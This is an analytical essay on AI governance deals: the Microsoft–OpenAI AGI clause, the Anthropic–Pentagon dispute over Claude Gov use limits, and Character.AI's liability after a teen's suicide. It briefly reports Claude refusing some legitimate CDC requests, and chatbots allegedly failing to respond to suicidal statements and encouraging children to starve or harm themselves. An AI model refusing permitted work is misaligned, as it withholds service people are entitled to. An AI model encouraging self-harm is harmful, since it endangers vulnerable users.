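Google bought DeepMind outright, whereas Microsoft invested about $13 billion in OpenAI without ever owning a majority of it. The deal gave Microsoft a licence to OpenAI's technology. Unusually, the licence excluded AGI, and OpenAI's nonprofit board decided when the company had reached it. In October 2025 the two companies gave outside experts part of that decision, and six months later they apparently dropped the exclusion.

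### What Microsoft received

Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019, $2 billion in 2021 and $10 billion in 2023 in return for a limited share of future profits, as Quartz (2026) reported from the trial of Musk's lawsuit. When OpenAI set up its for-profit subsidiary, it said the earliest investors could earn up to 100 times their money and anything above that would go to the nonprofit. Microsoft's overall terms were tighter. A January 2023 memo to Microsoft's board gave a target return of $92 billion on $13 billion, about seven times the investment, according to California Insider. The target would rise with inflation, and by another 20 percent a year from 2025 until OpenAI met it. After the 2025 restructuring, Microsoft held about 27 percent of the new public benefit corporation, a stake worth roughly $135 billion.

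The licence matters more for safety than the stake does, because it lets another company use OpenAI's technology. It has covered models, products built on them, and research, which the companies define as the confidential methods OpenAI uses to develop its systems. A company that has a model can run it and sell access to it, and may be able to build the next one itself if it also has the methods.

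Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told the jury that the agreements gave his company broad access to OpenAI's technology but no operational control, Redmond Channel Partner (2026) reported. Musk's lawyers disputed the distinction, and one reported term supports their case. Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, made the Charter's promise to stop competing with a safer rival and help it his top safety demand during the 2019 negotiations with Microsoft. According to his notes, which The New Yorker reported on and Tech Brew summarised, he learned as the deal closed that Microsoft could veto any merger with such a rival. Amodei now runs a competitor, so he is not a neutral witness. But if his notes are right, OpenAI gave an investor the power to block one of its main safety promises about a year after publishing it.

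### The original clause

When Microsoft first invested, OpenAI announced that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies". *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces how the companies described this limit from then on. OpenAI later said that its nonprofit's six-member board would decide when it had attained AGI. The resulting system would then be "excluded from IP [intellectual property] licenses and other commercial terms with Microsoft", according to wording quoted by VentureBeat. Under that wording, Microsoft would have kept its rights to older models and lost only its claim to the new system. Willison and others describe a broader cut-off that would have voided Microsoft's commercial rights. The companies have not published the contract that would show which description is correct.

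OpenAI's founders believed the public would suffer if a company with a profit motive developed AGI, according to Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*. The clause let OpenAI take a company's money without promising it AGI, which the founders did not want a company to own. It also left the decision to declare AGI to directors whose legal duty was to the nonprofit's mission. In Grossman and Hart's terms, the nonprofit sold specific rights to its early technology and kept the residual rights over AGI.

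As a safeguard this was narrow. The clause settled who could use AGI and had no bearing on how carefully OpenAI tested it.

### Why each side wanted a different answer

OpenAI stood to gain from declaring AGI early, because it could then keep its most valuable system from Microsoft and sell it on its own terms, while Microsoft stood to gain from a late declaration or none. Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft worried about a premature declaration, and that observers saw OpenAI's sole power to decide as possible leverage to end or change Microsoft's rights. OODA Loop summarised a press report that Altman and other OpenAI executives believed they were close to being able to declare AGI, while Nadella doubted that anyone could reach such a benchmark. Windows Central mentions claims that OpenAI considered declaring AGI based on a coding agent that could outdo an advanced human programmer.

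These are second-hand accounts of private talks, and both sides had reasons to exaggerate. Still, each company's reported view of the science matches its financial interest.

Using the clause would have been dangerous for OpenAI. The company warned investors in early 2026 that Microsoft supplied "a substantial portion of our financing and compute", according to Deccan Herald's *OpenAI IPO Risk*. OpenAI couldn't easily cut off a partner it depended on that much, so the clause was probably more useful to it as a threat, and as something it could give up in exchange for something else, than as a right it would use.

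The companies had already tried to make the trigger more precise. The Information reported in December 2024 that under their 2023 agreement, OpenAI would reach AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum total profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes this profit test as an addition to the usual definition, so a system would have to meet both.

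A profit figure is easier to check than a claim about intelligence, although someone still has to forecast whether a system can generate the profits. But the test suits the safeguard's purpose poorly, because a model might be able to do most human work, or cause great harm, years before anyone earns $100 billion from it. OpenAI didn't expect its first annual profit until 2029. Microsoft would lose its rights only once OpenAI could pay its investors in full, so the test does hardly anything to protect the public, though it protects the investors well. Musk's lawyer pointed out that the 20 percent increases would more than double Microsoft's $92 billion target in under four years. If the profit test followed the investors' entitlements, the threshold for AGI would have risen too.

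### The October 2025 revision

The companies signed a new agreement alongside the restructuring. As OpenAI (2025) announced, an independent expert panel would now have to verify any declaration of AGI. The other terms divided Microsoft's rights into pieces that ended at different times:

- The licence to models and products ran through 2032 and now included models made after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails".
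- The right to research methods ended when the panel verified AGI or at the end of 2030, whichever came first.
- OpenAI's payments of a share of its revenue continued until the panel verified AGI.
- Microsoft's rights were exclusive until AGI, and so was its position as the only cloud provider offering direct programming access to OpenAI's models.

By then, the original safeguard was mostly gone. Even after a verified declaration, Microsoft could have used OpenAI's AGI for years. It would have lost access to OpenAI's research methods, but the companies' definition of research excluded a model's architecture, its trained parameters and the code for running and fine-tuning it. Microsoft kept its rights to all of these. Models that OpenAI built only for internal use did count as research, so Microsoft would have lost access to those.

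In 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI*, Tyler Whitmer, a litigator who runs a legal advocacy group for safe technology, calls the end of the nonprofit's exclusive control over AGI a "poignant loss" for the public. But he thinks the attorneys general won far better terms than OpenAI had first proposed.

Microsoft also gained the right to pursue AGI alone or with other partners. If it used OpenAI's technology to do so before AGI was declared, its models had to stay within limits on computing power. The companies said these limits were well above the size of the systems used to train the leading models at the time. The limits would probably have done little to slow Microsoft at first, and they did not depend on whether a model was dangerous.

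### What the panel settled and left open

The panel stopped OpenAI from ending Microsoft's rights on its own. If a director called a coding agent AGI to get out of the contract, the director would have to persuade the panel's experts, who would ideally have no stake in the answer.

But the panel could act only after OpenAI had declared AGI. Neither Microsoft nor a regulator could ask the panel to review a system that OpenAI chose not to call AGI. OpenAI usually had a financial reason to declare, since it paid Microsoft about $2 billion for every $10 billion of sales. It might still have chosen not to, either to avoid alarming regulators or because Microsoft had offered it something better.

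OpenAI's announcement gave no definition of AGI for the panel to apply. The familiar definition, a system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, is open to dispute. The Daily Star's *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* asks whether anyone can measure this before the system is deployed, and what happens if legal or ethical concerns slow its use. The economic value of many jobs is also hard to determine. In February 2026 the companies stated that the contractual definition was unchanged, but again did not publish it. If it still included the profit test, the panel may have needed financial expertise more than technical expertise.

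The announcement also did not specify what evidence the panel would consider. A panel that sees only the tests OpenAI chooses to show it will tend to reach OpenAI's conclusion, and one that runs its own tests needs money, time and access to the model. The companies did not disclose who would choose the members either. If each side appointed half, the panel could split evenly. If both sides had to agree on every member, either could delay the process by rejecting candidates. Independent candidates are also scarce, because many of the people who understand these systems best have worked for an AI company, own shares in one or hope to work for one.

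### The terms since April 2026

The panel apparently never had to decide anything. On April 27, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced an amended agreement under which its payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison infers from this phrase that the AGI clause no longer applies, and The Irish Times' *OpenAI and Microsoft loosen ties in revised AI deal* (2026) reports that the companies scrapped it. OpenAI's announcement does not mention AGI or the panel.

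| | Original clause | October 2025 | Since April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides that AGI has arrived | OpenAI's nonprofit board | OpenAI declares it and a panel verifies | Apparently irrelevant to Microsoft's rights |
| Models and products | Only technology short of AGI | Through 2032, including AGI | Through 2032, no longer exclusive |
| Research methods | Only technology short of AGI | Until verification or the end of 2030 | OpenAI is winding down transfers |
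| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft | Only for technology short of AGI | Until verification | Through 2030, up to a total cap |

The Irish Times suggests that Microsoft will keep a non-exclusive licence after 2032, but according to OpenAI's announcement, the licence runs through 2032. OpenAI also said that it was winding down transfers of its most advanced research methods, except for what Microsoft needs to sell the products. The companies have not said when those transfers will end or whether the "safety guardrails" of 2025 still apply.

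Both companies had good commercial reasons for the change. OpenAI wanted to sell its products through other cloud providers, including Amazon, with which it had a $50 billion arrangement. Microsoft had been considering legal action over that arrangement. "We gave up exclusivity in return for certainty," a person familiar with Microsoft's position told the Financial Times, in an article reprinted by The Irish Times. This person added that Microsoft no longer had to fear the AGI clause. Microsoft also depends less on OpenAI than it did. *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models* (Sweezy, 2026) reported in June that Microsoft was developing its own advanced models. Its engineers will also still know the research methods they have already learned from OpenAI after the transfer of those methods ends.

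The two companies were free to remove the safeguard by agreement, and the public, which may have lost by it, had no say. California's agreement with OpenAI, signed six months earlier, would not have helped much, because it does not require notice to the attorney general when a commercial licence changes. When the companies removed the clause, some OpenAI executives reportedly believed that AGI was near and that the clause might soon matter.

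### The Deployment Safety Board and the test in India

The AGI clause concerned a system that did not yet exist, but the two companies also shared a safety duty for models they already had. Microsoft (2023) described this duty to the British government for its AI Safety Summit. The companies had jointly defined capability thresholds, and a joint Deployment Safety Board had to review any model that reached one before its first release or its use in another product. Reviewers would examine the model's capabilities, among other things. Microsoft said the process began in 2021 and that models including GPT-4 had gone through it.

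Microsoft reportedly tested GPT-4 on the public without the board's approval and against OpenAI's advice. The New Yorker reported in April 2026 that Microsoft had tested the model in India in 2022 through its search engine, Bing, without users' knowledge, according to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*. The magazine's reporters drew on more than 100 interviews and on internal documents.

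An earlier account by Keach Hagey of The Wall Street Journal, summarised in *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, also says that Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India without approval, and that Altman never told OpenAI's own board about the test. It says that in the winter of 2022 he assured the directors that the joint board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4, but Helen Toner, one of the directors, later learned that it had approved only one. Both accounts depend on insiders, some of whom had fallen out with Altman, and may share sources, so they do not fully confirm each other. Microsoft's statement to the British government could also be true, because the joint board may have reviewed GPT-4 after the test in India but before the general release in 2023.

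Only Altman is known to have faced consequences. The episode was one of several that led the directors to lose trust in him before they dismissed him in November 2023, though he soon returned. Microsoft expanded its partnership with OpenAI, investing its $10 billion at the beginning of 2023, within months or perhaps weeks of the test.

This duty had two of the four things a safety duty needs. The trigger was fairly clear, since a first release to the public is easy to recognise, and Microsoft had agreed to the review itself, so the duty didn't have to be extended to a company that had never accepted it. But there was no independent enforcer and no evident penalty for breach. Microsoft already had the model and needed nothing more from OpenAI to put it into Bing. OpenAI couldn't cut off access, as a developer normally can, because it ran on Microsoft's computers. It could have sued or refused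 to hand over the next model, but either would have put it in conflict with the company that funded it.

A better design would have required approval before OpenAI handed over the model, while OpenAI still had something Microsoft wanted. It would also have given OpenAI's nonprofit directors direct notice of every request and refusal, so that they did not have to rely on Altman to report them.

### Three kinds of trigger compared

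Suppose OpenAI builds a system in the middle of 2028 that can do most office work. If OpenAI's board alone decides, the board can declare AGI the same day. It could also have done so two years earlier over a good coding agent, or it might never do so. With a panel of experts, OpenAI has to make its case first, and if the experts take six months, Microsoft keeps receiving research methods during that time. With a fixed date at the end of 2032, nothing changes for another four and a half years.

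| Trigger | Manipulation | Delay | Fit to events |
|---|---|---|---|
| One party's judgment | Easy for the party that decides | None, if that party wants to act | Good only if it is honest and well informed |
| Expert panel | Harder, but possible through the choice of members and evidence | Weeks or months, and longer if only one party can start the process | Depends on the definition |
| Fixed date | Almost impossible, unless both parties agree to move the date | None | Poor, because technology does not follow the calendar |

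Microsoft and OpenAI moved from the first of these to the second and then to the third. A date makes sense for a commercial contract because both sides can plan around it and neither can manipulate it. It is a poor choice for a safety duty, since the danger depends on what the system can do. Dates can also be changed. The 2025 agreement extended Microsoft's licence to 2032, and the companies could extend it again.

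The October 2025 research term sensibly combined the panel's decision with a 2030 end date, which limited how long OpenAI or the panel could stall. A safety duty could discourage stalling by restricting a model from the moment someone raises a concern until the panel clears it. Delay would then hurt the developer instead of the public. Someone outside the deal would need the right to call the panel and appoint its members, and the parties would have to agree on the tests in advance. But a panel that can freeze a product for months will sometimes freeze a harmless one, and a competitor might trigger a freeze on purpose.

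Letting one party decide when a clause takes effect is also a worse idea for a promise to stop than it was for the AGI clause. OpenAI had a financial reason to declare AGI too early, and Microsoft had the money and the motive to object. A developer that has promised to halt when its model becomes dangerous has a reason to recognise the danger too late, and its business partners usually want the product too, so they have little reason to object.

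## Anthropic and the Pentagon: use limits when the customer is the state

Microsoft could test GPT-4 on the public without approval because it already had the model. Similarly, the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, already had Anthropic's Claude on its classified systems when the two fell out in early 2026 over how the military could use the model. The department could also punish its supplier in ways that no ordinary customer can.

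### What survives delivery

A developer has four main ways to limit what a customer does with a model. It can train the model to refuse certain requests, run software that detects and blocks misuse, make the customer accept a usage policy (a contractual list of forbidden uses), or stop supplying the service.

The military uses Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work that Anthropic has supplied through partner companies since March 2025. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic kept little of this control over those models, and the government did not dispute the evidence for this.

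| Safeguard | Ordinary commercial service | Claude Gov |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Shapes what the model will do | Remains in the model, which the department tests before use |
| Monitoring | Detects harmful activity and can sometimes intervene | Records risk scores that Anthropic cannot see, and cannot intervene |
| Usage policy | A contract, backed by monitoring | A contract only, since Anthropic has no direct view of how the department uses the model |
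| Withdrawal | Anthropic can cut off access | Anthropic cannot alter or shut down a delivered model, but can decline to supply the next one |

Training is the only technical safeguard that still works without Anthropic's involvement, but it is imprecise. A model asked to sort phone records may be unable to determine whether they belong to one foreign suspect or a million Americans. Training can also interfere with legitimate work. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's requests until Anthropic helped fix the problem.

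A supplier's withdrawal takes effect slowly. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) relays a CNBC report that the department used Claude in the Iran war even after its talks with Anthropic had collapsed. A supplier's leverage therefore comes mostly from the models it has yet to deliver. That leverage can still be considerable because AI changes quickly. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that Judge Gregory Katsas remarked at a hearing in May that AI in three months would be "totally different from the AI of today".

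### From negotiation to ultimatum

Anthropic's terms for the military were looser than its commercial ones. They allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. For two years the Pentagon seemed content with these terms. It gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years.

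In autumn 2025 the department asked the company to drop every restriction and permit "all lawful uses". In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, ordered his officials to put an "any lawful use" term into every contract for AI services. Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept the two bans.

On February 24 Hegseth gave Dario Amodei three days to accept. If Amodei refused, Hegseth would declare Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the government shut a company out of defence contracts. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the bans. These threats are hard to reconcile, since one treats the company as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it.

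Amodei publicly refused on February 26. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that nobody who did business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. The formal designation came on March 3, with a supporting four-page memo in which the under secretary Emil Michael called the company hostile. The next morning, Michael emailed Anthropic about the unfinished contract, writing, "I think we are very close here."

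### Two designations, two rulings

The department had designated Anthropic under two different laws, so the company had to sue in two courts.

In August Judge Rita Lin, in California, struck down the designation under the older law, which covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage a national security system. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for criticising it in public, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. By then the government accepted that Claude was no riskier than any other opaque AI model, and was discussing how to use Anthropic's newer Mythos model. It also conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth to forbid contractors from dealing with Anthropic.

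The second designation rested on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which covers risks from "any person". The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, upheld it by two votes to one on September 25. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority asked only whether Hegseth's judgment was reasonable and did not require any bad motive on Anthropic's part. According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, the majority also found that the exclusion was a response to the refused contract term, not to the company's advocacy. Judge Karen Henderson, who had called the department's action "a spectacular overreach" at the May hearing, dissented.

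The majority's reasoning could affect every AI developer that sells to the military. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after delivery, but the court found it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory supply updates. It also counted past refusals against the company, although Anthropic had since dealt with them. Training is the safeguard that best survives delivery, and the court treated it as part of the risk. Developers that train a model to decline something the department considers lawful may now be giving the department grounds to exclude them.

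Both rulings stand for now because they concern different laws. Lin's permanent injunction blocks the broader measures, while the second designation remains in force. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* advises defence contractors to treat the designation as an active requirement. In October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the panel had given the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The government opposed the request on November 18, according to Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026).

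Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full D.C. Circuit will probably take Anthropic's case, because it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. This is only modest evidence when we don't know how often the full court declined to step in.

### Who should decide

The government's case rests on democracy. Voters choose the president, who commands the armed forces, and the Congress that decides what is lawful, but they don't choose Anthropic's directors. Hegseth accused the company of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, makes the point more moderately for the America First Policy Institute. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its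 business, but he objects when a supplier the military depends on reserves control over lawful uses, because soldiers need to know before an operation that their tools will work.

Michael's account of a December 2025 meeting gives this argument some support. He says Anthropic's leaders told the department that it would have to call the company in real time if it wanted an exception to one of the bans. Anthropic may have meant this as flexibility, but it would have given a private company the residual right to decide unforeseen cases. A military would understandably refuse to share that power during a war.

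Amodei replied that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, and that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. He said the company banned the use of Claude for autonomous warfare because the model was not yet reliable enough and a mistake could be grave. He also argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was never written to address. If the department disagreed, he said, it could buy from another supplier, and he repeatedly offered to help with the move.

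That offer is the best part of Anthropic's reply. The democratic argument is a reason to keep a supplier from running a war, but not to make it sell on the customer's terms or lose its other customers if it refuses. The surveillance ban, however, is harder to defend as product advice, because it reflects a political view about what the law should forbid, and the public has no more control over Anthropic's founders than over any other company's.

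The two sides disagree about what Anthropic refused. Michael told CNBC in November that the company's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, but the court record from the negotiations shows only the two narrower bans.

### A ban compared with "lawful use"

Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said in February that the department had no interest in autonomous weapons without human involvement or in mass surveillance of Americans, which he noted was illegal, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. If so, the bans would hardly have restricted what it wanted to do. But a ban on specific uses and a promise of lawful use can lead to very different results once the law changes or people disagree about what it allows.

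Suppose a military agency buys location records covering 50 million Americans and asks a model to identify everyone who attended a protest. Government lawyers conclude, in a secret opinion, that this is legal because the records were for sale. A supplier that has agreed to all lawful uses could object under its contract only if a court rejected the opinion, and no court will consider it if nobody outside the government knows about the programme. If it found out about the programme, a supplier with Anthropic's ban on mass surveillance could object whatever the lawyers concluded, because tracking 50 million people is mass surveillance on any ordinary reading.

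The Pentagon must obey the law anyway, so a promise to do so adds little beyond a possible claim for breach of contract. The executive branch can also influence what the promise means by writing its own policies and legal opinions or asking Congress for new powers. A contract could reduce this problem by holding the Pentagon to the law as it stood on the day of signing.

Specific bans also cause problems, because people can disagree about what words like "mass" and "autonomous" mean. For example, they could disagree about whether it counts as lethal autonomous warfare when a defence system automatically fires at an incoming aircraft and kills the pilot. A ban broad enough to cover unforeseen abuses will also prohibit some uses that most people would accept.

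### OpenAI's agreement

OpenAI announced its own deal with the department within hours of the break with Anthropic. It appears to have accepted the standard for permitted use that Anthropic rejected. Hegseth's January order applied to every new AI contract, and a Pentagon official has since named OpenAI as a supporter of the standard.

The deal reportedly added a "safety layer". In a leaked internal memo, Amodei dismissed this as "safety theater" and accused OpenAI and the department of lying about it. He had just lost the customer to a competitor, so his verdict needs independent support.

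In principle, a technical layer could protect the public better than Anthropic's contractual bans did, because it could block a request that the developer never sees. It would have to do more than the monitor on Claude Gov, which only records scores. Its protection would also depend on who runs it and whether the department can insist on changes. If the layer blocked something the department considered lawful, then under the D.C. Circuit's reasoning the department could treat OpenAI as a supply-chain risk too, so the layer will probably last only as long as the department is happy with it.

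Google's later contract has a similar weakness, because it gives the company no veto.

### When the customer is also the enforcer

A supplier that suspects an ordinary customer of breaking a contract can gather evidence, stop deliveries and sue. Anthropic would have more trouble gathering evidence, because it could not see the department's prompts and much of the evidence of a breach would be classified. The enforcers in the earlier cases would also be of little help. California's attorney general, who can investigate OpenAI, does not supervise the American military, and the federal government's lawyers were defending the department.

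The state also had powers over Anthropic's other business, and its use of them made it expensive for the company to keep the two bans. This is the reverse of a commitment device, which is supposed to make breaking a promise expensive. The agreement of July 2025 was worth at most $100 million a year on average. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". Even at $2 billion, the loss would have been 20 times what the agreement brought in each year.

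The estimate comes from the company itself, and Lin blocked most of the measures before they took full effect. Anthropic also had the resources to fight, whereas a smaller supplier facing the same ultimatum would probably have given in.

### Courts, Congress and other suppliers

Neither court had to decide whether the department had obeyed the usage policy. The lawsuits were about the punishment of Anthropic, and even a complete victory for the company would leave the department free to buy a model with no such limits. Lin (2026) made this explicit in her preliminary order, which neither required the department to use Claude nor stopped it from changing suppliers. Courts can protect a company's right to refuse, but to protect the people who might be watched or killed, they need a case about how the model is used, brought by somebody who knows about that use.

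Congress could do more by passing a statute that bans the same two uses for every supplier's model. This would also address the government's democratic objection, because elected legislators would have made the decision. But the executive would still interpret and carry out the law, often in secret. Congress also made little use of its existing rights to information. The older of the two laws required Hegseth to tell congressional committees which less drastic measures he had considered. He sent six identical letters that did not discuss any, and Congress did not ask for more. A new statute would work better if it gave an independent inspector access to classified records of use, perhaps starting with the risk scores that Claude Gov already keeps.

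Suppliers could also refuse together. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other vendors who had never raised its concerns, so Anthropic's refusal kept Claude out of the disputed uses but did not necessarily prevent them. If every leading developer insisted on the same two bans, the department would have to accept them or use a weaker model. But the first developer to drop the bans would win the contract. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists a brief supporting Anthropic from employees of OpenAI and Google, who signed in a personal capacity while their employers continued to deal with the department.

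A formal pact between competitors might break antitrust law and would strengthen the complaint about unelected companies. It also could not stop the department from running an open-weight model, which requires no supplier's cooperation.

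## Character.AI and Google: staff and technology move, lawsuits follow

In August 2024 Google hired the founders of the start-up Character.AI and licensed its technology without buying the company, much as the Pentagon used Claude without owning any part of Anthropic. Character.AI kept its users and its app, which lets people talk to chatbots that play characters. In October the mother of a 14-year-old user who had died by suicide sued Character.AI, its founders and Google.

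### The founders leave Google and return

Google engineers Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas worked on LaMDA, an early chatbot model. In 2021 they wanted to release it to the public, but Google refused, citing its safety and fairness policies. This account comes from the mother's complaint, as summarised in the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida's *Order* (2025). The two men left that November to found Character.AI and launched their own chatbot about a year later. Google's policies no longer bound them, and they knew enough to build a similar product elsewhere.

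On August 2, 2024, Character.AI announced that its founders were returning to Google. Some of the research team moved with them. The deal was worth $2.7 billion, according to Fortune (2026). Google received a non-exclusive licence to the company's language models, according to Cai's *Google hires top talent from startup Character.AI, signs licensing deal* (2024). Character.AI could therefore keep using the models and license them to others. The deal also bought out the existing investors, according to Bloomberg's *Character.AI Co-Founders Hired by Google in Licensing Deal* (2024). Google gave up a convertible note, a loan that can turn into shares, and says it owns no part of the company.

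The price was nearly three times Character.AI's last known valuation of about $1 billion. Quartz, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that Google insiders named Shazeer's return as the biggest reason for the price. This fits Hart and Moore's theory that much of an asset's value can depend on people who are free to leave.

The Decoder's *Google acquires key AI talent and tech from Character.AI* reports that most of the employees stayed to run the app and that the general counsel, Dominic Perella, became interim chief executive. Character.AI therefore still owed its users whatever care the law required, but it had lost the people who designed the product. Shazeer helped lead Google's Gemini models and has since moved to OpenAI, according to Harrison Dupré's *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (2026).

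### Who inherits the liabilities

In a merger, the surviving company automatically takes on the other's liabilities. If a buyer purchases a company's shares instead, that company keeps its liabilities. A buyer of assets generally doesn't take on the seller's liabilities. A licence is even further from a merger, because the owner keeps the asset and only lets someone else use it. Employees who change jobs don't bring their old employer's liabilities with them, but they remain responsible for their own wrongs.

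Successor liability is the main way around these rules. Troutman Pepper's *Successor Liability and Bankruptcy Sales* (2023) describes it as legal theories that let a creditor recover from whoever took over the debtor's assets or business. Courts usually recognise four exceptions to the rule that protects asset buyers. No court has applied these exceptions to Google's deal, and a claimant would first have to show that a licence and some hiring amounted to a transfer of the business.

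| Exception | When it applies | How it fits the Google deal |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | The buyer accepts the liabilities, expressly or by implication | Unknown, because the companies have not published the contract |
| De facto merger | The seller's business and owners carry on inside the buyer, and the seller soon closes | Founders and researchers moved, but the investors left and Character.AI ran the app for two more years |
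| Mere continuation | The buyer is really the old company under a new name, with the same owners and managers | Poorly, since Google was a separate company with its own owners and Character.AI survived |
| Fraud | The parties made the transfer to escape liabilities | Depends on what they knew and how much money they left behind |

A promise by Google to pay for injuries to Character.AI's users would be much stronger evidence that it agreed to take on the company's liabilities than a promise to cover only the founders' legal costs. The investors' exit is a serious obstacle to showing a de facto merger, because courts often look for sellers who become shareholders of the buyer. A claimant could answer with evidence that the remaining company was never meant to last, such as a plan to close the app once Google had the researchers.

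Fraud would probably take the most investigation. The boy died about five months before the deal, so a claimant would look for messages in which the companies discussed possible lawsuits, and ask how much of the $2.7 billion stayed with Character.AI. The company was losing $8 million to $9 million a month before it filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. At that rate, even a tenth of the money would have lasted at least two and a half years, which suggests that the company kept very little of it. But companies may pay out investors for honest reasons, and a buyer that pays far more than the last valuation doesn't look like it is helping to strip a company of its assets at a low price.

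### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer III started using the Character.AI app in April 2023 and died in February 2024. He felt he had fallen in love with a chatbot that played a "Game of Thrones" character. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued over a defective product, wrongful death, deceptive trade practices, unjust enrichment and intentional infliction of emotional distress. She alleged that Character.AI failed to offer help or alert her when he expressed suicidal thoughts, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Google and Character.AI to settle lawsuits alleging chatbots harmed teens* (2026).

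Garcia's lawyers used two theories to accuse Google of wrongdoing of its own before the 2024 deal. Her case did not depend on successor liability. The deal came after her son's death, so it could not have caused the death.

The first theory treated Google as a component manufacturer. Under Florida law, such a manufacturer is liable if its component was defective and caused the harm, or if it substantially participated in integrating the component into a product and the integration made the product defective. Garcia alleged that Google had contributed intellectual property and AI technology to the app and supplied computing services the app needed to run.

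The second theory was that Google had aided and abetted Character.AI. Garcia had to allege that Google actually knew of the wrongdoing and gave substantial help. She pointed to research by Google employees on the dangers of its chatbot models, and to cloud services that Google had tailored to Character.AI.

On May 21, 2025, Judge Anne Conway allowed both theories to proceed. She had to assume that Garcia's factual allegations were true, so she decided only that they would be enough if Garcia proved them. She distinguished Google's tailored services from the ordinary services a social network offers everyone. She also noted that it would not have been enough for Character.AI to use technology similar to LaMDA that Google had made public.

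The companies had argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbots' output as speech. Conway was not prepared to accept this at that stage. She treated the app as a product where Garcia's claims concerned its design, and dismissed only the emotional-distress claim, according to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*. The founders had also objected that the Florida court had no jurisdiction over them, but Conway let Garcia gather evidence on this and allowed them to object again after 90 days. Garcia's allegation that they had left behind "a shell of a company" helped her on jurisdiction because it supported her argument that the founders and the company were legally the same.

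Google said that the two companies were "entirely separate" and that it had not designed or managed any part of the app. In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, the legal scholar Goldman found the reasoning about Google's knowledge weak. Google knew in 2021 that an early model had problems, but either company might have fixed them before Setzer used the app. Goldman is right that knowing about the early model does not amount to knowing about the later product, and Garcia would have had to prove the connection at trial.

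On January 7, 2026, the parties told the court they had agreed to settle. The agreement included the founders and Google, and the defendants also settled four other cases in New York, Colorado and Texas, according to ABC 17 News. The terms were not public. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reported that the Florida court dismissed the case but gave the parties 90 days to complete the settlement or ask to reopen it. Nine months later, when Character.AI went bankrupt, CNA's *US states seek children's data protections in Character.AI bankruptcy* still described its settlements with five families as preliminary.

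No court decided whether the app caused Setzer's death, whether Google supplied a defective component, what Google knew, or whether the 2024 deal made Google responsible for anything. Conway's order may encourage other families to sue a chatbot's technology suppliers, but other judges don't have to follow it.

### Safety changes before and after the suits

Until August 2024 the app was rated for ages 12 and over. After Garcia sued that October, Character.AI introduced a separate version for under-18s and a feature that shows parents how their children use the app. In late October 2025 it announced that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s by November 25 and limit it to two hours a day until then, according to Decrypt's *Character.AI Halts Teen Chats After Tragedies*.

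That announcement came a year after Garcia sued and five months after Conway's ruling. Lawsuits probably contributed to it, but Character.AI also faced other pressure. The Federal Trade Commission had ordered it to explain how it protected minors, and senators had just proposed banning AI companions for them. The company cited feedback from regulators, safety experts and parents.

The earlier changes may not have worked well. Kentucky sued Character.AI in January 2026, and its complaint alleges that in conversations from 2025, chatbots encouraged users, some of them children, to starve or hurt themselves. In *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges*, Oberoi (2026) reports being unable to reproduce this behaviour that October, after the company had added further safeguards. The complaint is one side's account, but if it is accurate, the app was still unsafe after a year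 of litigation over a child's death.

### The bankruptcy sale

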